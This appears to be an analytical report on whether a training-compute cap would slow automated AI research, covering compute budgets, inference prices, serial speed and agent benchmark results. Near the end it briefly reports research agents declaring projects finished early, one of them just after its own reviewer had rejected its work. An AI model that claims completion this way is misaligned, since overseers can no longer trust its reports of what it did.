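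For a time, automated researchers could therefore work inside AI companies while almost nobody else could afford anything similar. Ord sees some good in this, since researchers could study such systems, and policymakers could see them demonstrated, before they had much effect on society. But the company would have to share access and set aside compute for this. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

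At $10,000 an hour per system, a company's total budget becomes the main limit even on internal use. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute of all kinds in the first half of 2026. That would have paid for only about 200 such systems running around the clock over those six months, with nothing left for training or serving customers.

### How do companies divide their compute?

Outsiders know roughly how OpenAI and Anthropic split their compute between customers and everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware estimates the figures for Anthropic.

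| Company and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | less than half | more than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% paid, plus up to 5% free | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% paid, plus up to 7% free | at least 66% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions, so there is no standard split. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that it can shift chips freely between uses. The right-hand column also combines large training runs, which a cap would limit, with work that the cap would not restrict. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

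Neither company has published the share that goes to internal agents, but Anthropic has given some indication of their scale. In April 2026, its staff's use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly spending on personnel (excluding pay in shares) for the first time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

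This gives a rough estimate of internal use as a share of compute. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees in April and paid them an average of $300,000 a year in cash, its payroll was $100 million a month. Dividing that by 6.8 to convert customer prices into costs gives about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the company's monthly compute bill that spring. If internal use then grew at a steady rate, it doubled every month and cost about $470 million a month by September, a quarter of the spring bill. Growth was probably uneven, so the true September share could have been much lower. The total also includes use by sales and operations staff.

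Business Standard quotes Anthropic's belief that compute devoted to internal use "compounds these gains", because each version of Claude helps to build the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this feedback loop as the core of the company's business plan and notes that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic has the motive and, for now, the money to spend heavily on internal inference, although its chip contracts will eventually cost an estimated $103 billion a year.

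### How many automated researchers could a company run?

The number depends on how many tokens the company can generate and how many each researcher needs:

researchers = (chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ (tokens per researcher-second × inference multiplier).

A researcher-second is the amount of work a human researcher does in one second. The formula takes the number of tokens a better-trained model would need for this work and applies the multiplier for a capped model.

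Epoch AI estimates how many chips five leading developers had at the end of 2025, converting different chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide. Anthropic's, for example, is 0.84 to 1.72 million.

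The other inputs here are assumptions:

- Research agents get 10 per cent of Anthropic's chips, or 119,000. This lies between the low and high estimates of internal use above.
- Each chip generates 500 tokens per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, a model using 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the calculation assumes that the chip achieves a tenth of its maximum speed.
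- The better-trained model needs 50 tokens per researcher-second, or 180,000 tokens for an hour of human work.

Without any multiplier, the company could run

(119,000 × 500) ÷ 50 = 1.19 million researchers.

Each automated researcher would use a tenth of a chip. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about $2 per chip-hour, so an automated researcher would cost 20 cents an hour. The table applies the multipliers from the previous section's three-year example, in which a cap held training compute to about a 37th of its uncapped level. The last column multiplies the compute cost by 6.8 to allow for lost sales.

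| Inference multiplier | Automated researchers | Compute cost per hour of work | With lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,190,000 | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| 37 | 32,000 | $7 | $50 |
| 66 | 18,000 | $13 | $90 |
| 157 | 7,600 | $31 | $215 |
| 1,370 | 870 | $274 | $1,900 |

Ord explains that a company using 100 times as much inference per task can run only 1 per cent as many copies on the same chips. By his estimate, Amodei's "millions" of copies of a new model would become tens of thousands. Ord adds that one could equally think of the systems as running 100 times slower, which may be the more serious problem for research whose steps must be done in order.

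Even the smaller numbers in the table are large for a research team. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total in September 2026, and automated researchers can work nights and weekends. In every row but the last, an automated researcher costs less than the assumed $250 an hour for a human one, even counting lost sales. All of this assumes that the extra inference brings the capped model up to the level of the better one, which is doubtful for the hardest research.

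The rows for 66 and 157 are somewhat pessimistic because those multipliers are based on token counts, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the capped model were six times smaller, both rows would allow about six times as many researchers.

Actual use suggests a larger error in the other direction. Soni reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The formula, with no multiplier, gives 40 times that number. Agents may have received much less than a tenth of the chips, or each may have used far more compute than the formula assumes, since agents often work with very long texts and large models. If higher compute use per agent explains the whole difference, the company could run one-fortieth as many researchers as the table shows, each at 40 times the cost. At a multiplier of 66,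 it could run about 450, at over $500 an hour each, not counting any lost sales. It could then afford internal use only for selected problems.

Thirty thousand agents may do the work of more or fewer than 30,000 researchers. Nobody outside the companies can narrow the range much without figures for how much compute agents use and how much useful work they finish.

### How fast are inference prices falling?

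A multiplier that is too expensive now may be affordable in two years because inference prices are falling. Estimates of the yearly decline range from about 5-fold to tens of thousands-fold, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | price of reaching a given benchmark performance | 5x to 10x |
| Epoch AI, cited by Ruiloba Portilla | price per token at a given level of performance | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
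| Scher, cited by Ruiloba Portilla | price per million tokens | about 82x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | cost of running one benchmark index | 73x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted averages | the same | 27x or about 32,000x |

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run, because it may need many more tokens to finish the job. Ruiloba Portilla therefore multiplied price by the number of tokens to get the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that could reach it.

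The estimate also depends heavily on which scores an analyst includes and how much weight each one gets. The median fall across the scores was 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-fitting trends was about 32,000-fold, largely because of one score whose series included o1, an expensive model that used many tokens. Without that score, the average was 27-fold. An estimate that can change by a factor of over 1,000 when one score is left out shouldn't carry much weight in a forecast.

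The rate at which prices fall affects the timing less than one might expect. For Ord's $10,000-an-hour system to cost the same as the assumed $250-an-hour researcher, its price has to fall 40-fold. This takes 2.3 years at 5-fold a year, 1.6 years at 10-fold, 11 months at 50-fold, and 10 months at 73-fold. Ord expects expensive systems to get cheaper, and thinks that how fast they do so will determine when they spread through society.

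But a capped company can't simply apply these rates to its own costs. The rates measure how quickly an existing level of performance gets cheaper, often because a newer, smaller model can reach it. An automated researcher at the frontier has no cheaper equivalent yet. Developers have also cut running costs by training small models for longer, which takes training compute that a cap would limit. Under a tight cap, prices would probably fall more slowly.

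Better hardware explains only a small part of the trend. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But rental prices for graphics chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. A company that must rent more chips for its agents could pay more for each hour of chip time even as the price of a given result falls.

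A company using its own model also pays the cost of running it, not the price customers pay. Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later, so some of the benefit of cheaper inference went into its margins. More recently, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while preserving its margins. This is evidence that newer, more capable models can also get cheaper to run.

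### Would a cap release chips for research?

A company that couldn't carry out a larger training run would have chips to spare, but probably not enough to multiply its research compute many times over. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would probably have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months, or an eighth of its compute for the year. If research agents previously had a tenth of the compute and the cap gave them that eighth as well, their compute budget would grow 2.25-fold.

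At the exchange rate of 1.16 from the previous section, the required multiplier grows about fourfold with each year of the cap, so the released chips would offset about seven months of that growth. If the reinforcement learning for the larger model would have taken as much compute as its pre-training, the cap would release twice as much compute and offset about 11 months. Agents wouldn't get all of the released compute, because customers and experiments would compete for the same chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers compute allocation among other things, warns that its numbers would shift if companies coordinated on pacing. It is hard to predict how far the allocation would shift towards agents.

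A cap could eventually lead companies to order fewer chips, since larger training runs are one reason to buy them. But Anthropic would still be paying for most of its chips for several years after a cap began. Its agreements with Google and Amazon run until 2033 and 2036 and commit it to minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contract with SpaceXAI is easier to leave, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

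New supply matters more than released chips. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At the same exchange rate, another fourfold rise each year would just match the growth in inference each automated researcher needs, so the company could run a constant number of researchers at the level of an uncapped model. At the much worse rate of 2, the inference needed per researcher would grow 11-fold a year, so the number of researchers would fall by nearly two-thirds annually even if capacity kept quadrupling.

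OpenAI and Anthropic have room to grow rapidly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of that capacity at the end of 2025. Power wouldn't prevent a company from running thousands of automated researchers. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, and under the assumptions in the researcher table, 18,000 researchers at a multiplier of 66 would use about 130 megawatts. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If agents use 40 times more compute than the table assumes, however, the same 18,000 researchers would need about 5 gigawatts, nearly all of one company's power.

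The leading AI companies can expand their compute faster than the world total only until they hold most of it. World capacity tripled in 2025. If the two leaders together started with a fifth of it and quadrupled their compute every year while the total kept tripling, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. In May 2026 Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

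A slowdown in chip supply would affect training too, so it wouldn't necessarily hurt a capped company more than an uncapped one. If supply held everyone to threefold growth a year, uncapped training compute could hardly keep growing fivefold. If it also grew threefold, against 1.5-fold under the cap, the gap in training compute would double each year. At the rate of 1.16, the inference required per researcher would then grow about 2.2-fold a year, and a capped company whose chips tripled annually could run about a third more researchers each year. At the rate of 2, the inference required per researcher would grow fourfold, and the number of researchers would shrink by a quarter each year.

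## How far does serial speed limit automated research?

Limited serial speed could cancel most of the benefit of automated research under a training compute cap if the extra inference goes into longer chains of reasoning. A company can pay for thousands of copies of a model to work in parallel, but the fastest service for a leading model in 2026 runs each copy only about 14 times faster than the ordinary service does. Experiments also take time that faster reasoning can't shorten. The benefit therefore depends largely on how far the company can split its research into parts that can run at the same time.

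### Why is speed harder to buy than parallel work?

A language model has to finish each token before it can start the next. For every token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, or 70 billion bytes at one byte each. An H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. A single chip working this way can't give any user more than about 47 tokens per second.

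A chip can serve many requests each time it reads the model's weights from memory, though. By the formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 can work on about 300 requests at once before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Three hundred short attempts at a problem therefore take about as long as one, and each costs about a 300th as much as an attempt run alone. Real savings are smaller but still large. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which handling 48 requests at once instead of 8 cut costs by a factor of 2.6.

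To make a single answer faster, a company can split the weights among several chips, each of which reads only its share. The chips must then combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as more chips take part. Erdil's simplified formula is

time per token = 8 µs × L × (√G − 1) + W ÷ (G × B),

where L is the number of layers, G the number of chips, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the bytes each chip can read per second. The first term is the time for exchanges and the second is the time for reading. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, 8 chips give about 155 tokens per second and 26 chips give about 235, which is the maximum. With 104 chips the speed falls back to about 159, because the chips spend nearly all their time exchanging results.

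Speed also becomes very expensive near the maximum. In Erdil's more detailed model, an economical set-up runs the larger Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens per second for $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest set-up reaches 122 tokens per second but devotes 48 chips to a single request. At his price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $219 per million tokens, or 167 times as much for twice the speed. A company would probably choose a speed slightly below the maximum, so that several requests could still share the chips.

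Software can speed up token generation somewhat. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, instead of running a full pass for each one. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token, if the large model accepts 80 per cent of the drafted tokens. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, speed at a given cost rose by only about 25 per cent per generation. In the three-year example above, the inference a capped model needs grows about fourfold every year.

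Research agents work with long texts, which slow down token generation. For each new token, the chip must read the model's weights and a stored record of the request's earlier text, which separate requests can't share. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text, Mistral Large 2's record is 36 billion bytes, so when the chip processes more than about seven requests at once, the records take longer to read than the weights. Some newer designs shrink the record; DeepSeek-V3's is about a sixth of the size for the same text.

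A capped company does have one advantage, which is that its smaller models would run faster. By Erdil's rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters. If the capped model were six times smaller, as in the earlier example, it would produce tokens about 2.4 times faster. But if it needed 66 times as many tokens, it would still take about 27 times as long to do the same work.

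### How fast are the fastest services?

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). This "Ultrafast" service runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer. According to Cerebras (2026), the wafer holds the weights in memory beside its processing cores and can read them more than 6,000 times faster than an H100 can. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds a group of whole layers and passes only small intermediate results to the next, which avoids most of the exchanges that slow down ordinary chips.

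Independent measurements support speeds of this order. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second. The next-fastest provider, which used ordinary graphics chips, was 6.7 times slower. OpenAI's own figure of 750 tokens per second is a maximum, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that the company didn't say how many requests reach it.

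These speeds give the following times for a task that needs 10 million tokens in sequence. The last column assumes a capped model needs 66 times as many tokens, all in sequence.

| Tokens per second | Example | 10 million tokens | 660 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 hours | 145 days |
| 100 | | 28 hours | 76 days |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 3.7 hours | 10 days |
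| 1,000 | slightly above Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 2.8 hours | 7.6 days |

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the speed for Opus 5. A model can't fit 660 million tokens in its context window. GPT-6 Astra's window, for example, holds about a million, so an agent on such a task would have to keep summarising its earlier work, and could lose something important each time.

The price of faster inference fell during 2026. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 launched at up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By late 2026, OpenAI charged three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on its GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times in March 2027, according to its *Flagship models* page.

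Even a sixfold premium would be cheap for important research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens, so 10 million tokens cost $500, or $3,000 with the premium. If the premium bought the same speed-up that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the extra $2,500 would save about 48 hours, at $52 per hour saved. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where speed matters less, but a company whose next research step depended on the result would have good reason to pay.

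Such a company can therefore buy a 14-fold speed-up fairly cheaply, but no one sells a 200-fold one. It may also struggle to get enough fast hardware. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts, in stages up to 2028, while forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026.

### Could an automated researcher be slower than a person?

Amodei estimated in 2024 that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord points out that this advantage could vanish if they reach human-level ability through inference scaling. A system that works 10 times faster than a person but needs 100 times as much sequential inference to do the job well takes 10 times as long as the person. With the same increase in inference, a system that starts out 100 times faster takes as long as the person.

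The researcher table above is based on a well-trained model needing 50 tokens to do what a person does in a second, which is more cautious than Amodei's assumption. At 53 tokens per second, such a model works at about human speed, and at 750 it works 15 times faster. If a capped model needs 66 times as many tokens in sequence, it works at only 0.23 of human speed even at 750 tokens per second, so it takes more than four hours to do an hour of human work. At 53 tokens per second, it takes more than 60 hours.

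The 50-token figure is very uncertain. If the true number is 5, all these speeds are ten times higher, and the capped model would work at a little over twice human speed on the fastest service but still at about a sixth of human speed on an ordinary one.

A company that wants one result by next month would much rather have one researcher who works a hundred times faster than a hundred slow ones, even though both options can get the same amount of work done in a day.

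### Long chains or many attempts?

The slowdown depends on how much of the extra inference has to happen in order. A company could use 66 times as many tokens in several ways. One very long chain would slow the work by a factor of 66, while 66 ordinary attempts side by side wouldn't slow it. A mix of the two, with 11 attempts that are each six times longer, would slow it by a factor of 6. Picking the best of several attempts would take additional time. On the 750-token service, the mixed option would work at 2.5 times human speed.

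But these options don't give equally good results. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait". This raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 15 to 17 (50 to 57 per cent). The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and extending the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

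They also tried taking a majority vote among up to 64 parallel answers, but this couldn't match the longer reasoning. They took this as support for their view that sequential inference works better. The comparison isn't fair, because the voting used the original model, while the longer reasoning used a version fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. Fine-tuning alone had raised the score from 27 to 50 per cent, far more than the longer reasoning added. A majority vote is also a much weaker way to choose between answers than a reliable checker.

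The multiplier of 66 comes from a study that compared runs of different lengths and excluded repeated sampling, so it is mainly evidence about longer reasoning. Making 66 separate attempts might not work as well. Separate attempts are most likely to work where a single attempt already succeeds occasionally, as GPT-6 Astra's did on a few of the Erdős conjectures.

Some problems are hard to speed up by working in parallel. A computation's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can share out the operations, but they can't make the computation finish faster than its depth allows. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes several problems as inherently serial, including the behaviour of physical systems, sequential decision-making and cellular automata. In a cellular automaton, simple cells repeatedly change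 state according to the states of their neighbours. For some rules, nobody knows a much quicker way to find the state after a million steps than working through them in order. Many results of this kind depend on unproved assumptions in complexity theory that most experts believe.

No such theorem covers the search for better AI methods. Ideas are easy to propose in parallel, since a thousand copies of a model can each suggest an optimiser (a procedure for adjusting the weights during training). Working out why a training run failed is much more sequential, because each test depends on what the last one ruled out.

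### How long do experiments take?

Training a model is a serial process, since the developer can't calculate the next adjustment to the weights until the previous one is finished. If a run needs 50,000 adjustments and each takes at least half a second, it lasts at least about seven hours, however many chips the company has. Larger batches of data reduce the number of adjustments needed, but only up to a point.

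How long an experiment takes depends heavily on its size. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their model in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. An agent producing 750 tokens per second could write over a million tokens while waiting for that run to finish. The hypothetical 10^27 FLOP run mentioned earlier would have taken three months.

A cap would shorten the longest runs. In the earlier example, the largest permitted run after three years would use about a 37th of the compute of the largest uncapped run. If the company could use the same number of chips just as efficiently, the capped run would take about two and a half days instead of three months. The company would then get the results of its final training runs much sooner and could do more of them.

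Faster inference can shorten some experiments too. OpenAI writes that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they see this loop shortening so that several rounds fit in a working day. This is plausible for experiments that consist mainly of running a model, such as evaluations. Faster inference could also help with reinforcement learning, where the model has to finish its attempts before the developer can learn from them. But it doesn't speed up pre-training a trial model.

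### How much does waiting slow a project down?

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a project spends a share t of its time on thinking and a share w on waiting, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (w + t/s)

times as fast. Take a hypothetical project in which people spend 60 per cent of the time thinking and 40 per cent waiting for experiments.

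| Speed of thinking compared with a person | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 100x | 2.46x |
| 30x | 2.4x |
| 15x | 2.3x |
| 1x | 1x |
| 0.5x | 0.63x |
| 0.23x | 0.33x |
| 0.1x | 0.16x |

Faster thinking can't speed the project up to more than 2.5 times its human pace, but slower thinking can slow it down without limit. A system that thinks at half human speed cuts the project to 0.63 of its human pace, and one that thinks at a tenth of human speed cuts it to about a sixth. A cap that reduces thinking from 100 times human speed to 15 times therefore slows this project only a little, while one that pushes thinking below human speed can slow it a great deal. With the multiplier of 66 on the 750-token service, the project would take three times as long as it takes people.

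Cerebras's own tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-5.6 Sol produced tokens up to 14 times faster, but it finished a sample of professional tasks, such as legal and engineering documents, only 5.6 times faster, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times faster. If every token came 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks, and 8 per cent on the exam questions, was spent on something other than producing tokens. That share would be much larger in research with long training runs.

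### Ways to reduce the delay

Smaller experiments would reduce the waiting. If every trial in the hypothetical project took a tenth as long, waiting would fall from 40 to 4 per cent of the original time, and thinking 30 times faster would make the project about 17 times as fast instead of 2.4. The company would need some assurance that results from small models hold for larger ones. Shorter trials help little, however, when thinking is slow. At 0.23 of human speed, the same change would raise the project's pace only from 0.33 to 0.37 of the original.

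A company can also stop bad experiments early. Suppose it runs trials one after another, nine out of ten fail, and each failure is clear after a fifth of the planned time. The average trial then takes 28 per cent of its planned time, and with thinking 30 times faster, the project runs at 7.6 times human pace. If the trials run side by side, the company still has to wait for the longest one, so stopping the others frees chips but saves little time. Early stopping also discards methods that start slowly but would have done best in the end.

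Automated researchers can work all 168 hours of the week, so a system that thinks as fast as a person gets through 4.2 times as much thinking in a week as someone who works 40 hours. If the project's 60 per cent of thinking time includes the nights and weekends when its staff were away, working around the clock makes a large difference to slow systems. A system that thinks at half human speed would finish the project 1.5 times as fast as people would, instead of 0.63 times as fast. One that thinks at 0.23 of human speed would almost keep up with them. But a capped system on an ordinary service, at 53 tokens per second and with the multiplier of 66, would still manage only about a tenth of the human pace.

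The most effective way to make up for the delay is to run many projects at once. An agent that is waiting for an experiment uses almost no inference, so the company can give that agent's share of the chips to another project. If each project runs at a third of human pace, each still finishes late, but 300 of them together produce as much as 100 human projects. The company may be able to run thousands of automated researchers.

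This works only as long as the projects don't need each other's results. If an advance requires 12 discoveries in a row, and each would take people a month, people would finish in a year and the slower system in three. Extra copies could shorten a step by trying several approaches at once, but they couldn't start the next step until that one was finished. AI research contains both kinds of work. Separate teams can develop a better optimiser and better training data at the same time. But reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning had to wait for models that already solved some of the problems, because a model that never succeeds is never rewarded.

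## What have AI systems achieved in AI research, and how much was due to inference?

AI systems write much of the code at the leading AI companies, and by autumn 2026 the best ones could beat expert researchers at raising a measurable score in small experiments. They have done much worse at open-ended research, where nobody supplies a score. Extra inference explains some of the progress, but in the few tests that allow a comparison, switching to a newer model has usually helped more.

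Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* groups the work of AI research into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs, and research, which includes deciding what to try. These tasks differ in how soon anyone can tell whether they went well. Code runs or crashes within minutes, while an experiment may take days to produce a number. Choosing a good question is the hardest part to grade, while optimising a score, such as a model's training time, is easy because the goal is fixed.

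### Early cases from 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published one of the first direct comparisons of AI agents with people. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making graphics-chip code run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts and ran agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview on the same tasks. An agent could use a longer time budget by making several separate attempts and keeping the best.

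With two hours for each of METR's tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents started fast because they could write and test code within minutes, but they gained less from additional time than the experts. METR warned that the tasks were smaller than real research projects, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback.

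Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used more inference in a structured search. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the system bases its next proposals on the best versions so far. It found a way to speed up a matrix multiplication in Gemini's training software by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. On a $1 billion training run, that would be worth about $10 million.

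DeepMind also ran reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems. Results were worse without the evolutionary search and worse when the system used only a small model, so both the search and the quality of the model contributed, at least on those problems.

### How well can AI systems optimise a score?

Anthropic regularly gives its new models the code for training a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, made it about 3 times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, made it about 52 times as fast. Because these are two different models, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from using more tokens.

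It is also a poor guide to how much AI could speed up real training runs, because engineers have already removed most of the waste from those. The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of what agents can add to well-optimised code. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the record from about 45 minutes to under 2.

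In July 2026, METR (2026) tested six models on the speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for inference and experiments over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent.

METR estimated from interviews with top contributors that each 1 per cent gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 per cent. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget. The six models had horizons from zero to $3,300. The labour cost is very uncertain, but METR argues that changing it wouldn't much alter the efficiency gain from using agents.

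The speedrun's maintainer thought about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain, and half of GPT-5.5's, came from changes worth adopting. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would cut costs but probably wouldn't raise the largest speed-up the agents reached.

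One possible explanation, from Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), is that if an agent can find only the easier improvements, it finds them quickly and then runs out, however large its budget. Even if a company gets more from spending $1,000 on an agent than on a person, it therefore can't expect to double the gain by running the agent twice, because the second run mostly finds the same improvements. The RE-Bench results fit this pattern.

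Agents can still find easy improvements that people have missed. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code for training a small model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, for an 11 per cent improvement. Only about 3 per cent succeeded, but each test took five minutes on one H100.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, used the same approach on a much larger scale in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Its agents, running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 trial runs, using about 14,000 hours of otherwise idle time on H200s, a later Nvidia chip. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the trials cost about $35,000.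 Companies with spare chips under a training-compute cap could run many searches like this one.

By autumn, agents were doing better against experts on a wider set of problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduced eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

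The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the experiment time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the experiment time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for the experts. It reached good results sooner, but its final improvement over a simple starting solution was only about 14 per cent larger than the experts'.

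### Choosing questions and judging results

All of these tests gave the models a goal. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't measure whether models can choose a problem worth solving, but they did find weaknesses in how models judge results. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation.

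The researchers also used an AI model to classify 540 final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their final submissions, 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent much, so this result is weak evidence that models can't have original ideas, though it does suggest that optimisation on this scale seldom needs new ideas.

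*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a harder test. Agents running Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Both agents spent less than half of the money available for inference. In one project, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had another 110 hours but never revised its approach again. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its work again.

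Other researchers have also found that agents stop early. METR's speedrun program had to push agents to continue, because they often announced that they were finished before trying very hard. On another benchmark, PostTrainBench, the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand each time it stopped early. Better prompts or training might fix this, but a larger inference budget can't help if the agent stops before using it. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and both used models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since surpassed.

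### How much have the companies sped up?

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best data on this question, but they also have an interest in how that data looks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. At the $250 an hour assumed earlier, a researcher costs $2,000 a day, so at customer prices some researchers' agents already cost more than the researchers themselves.

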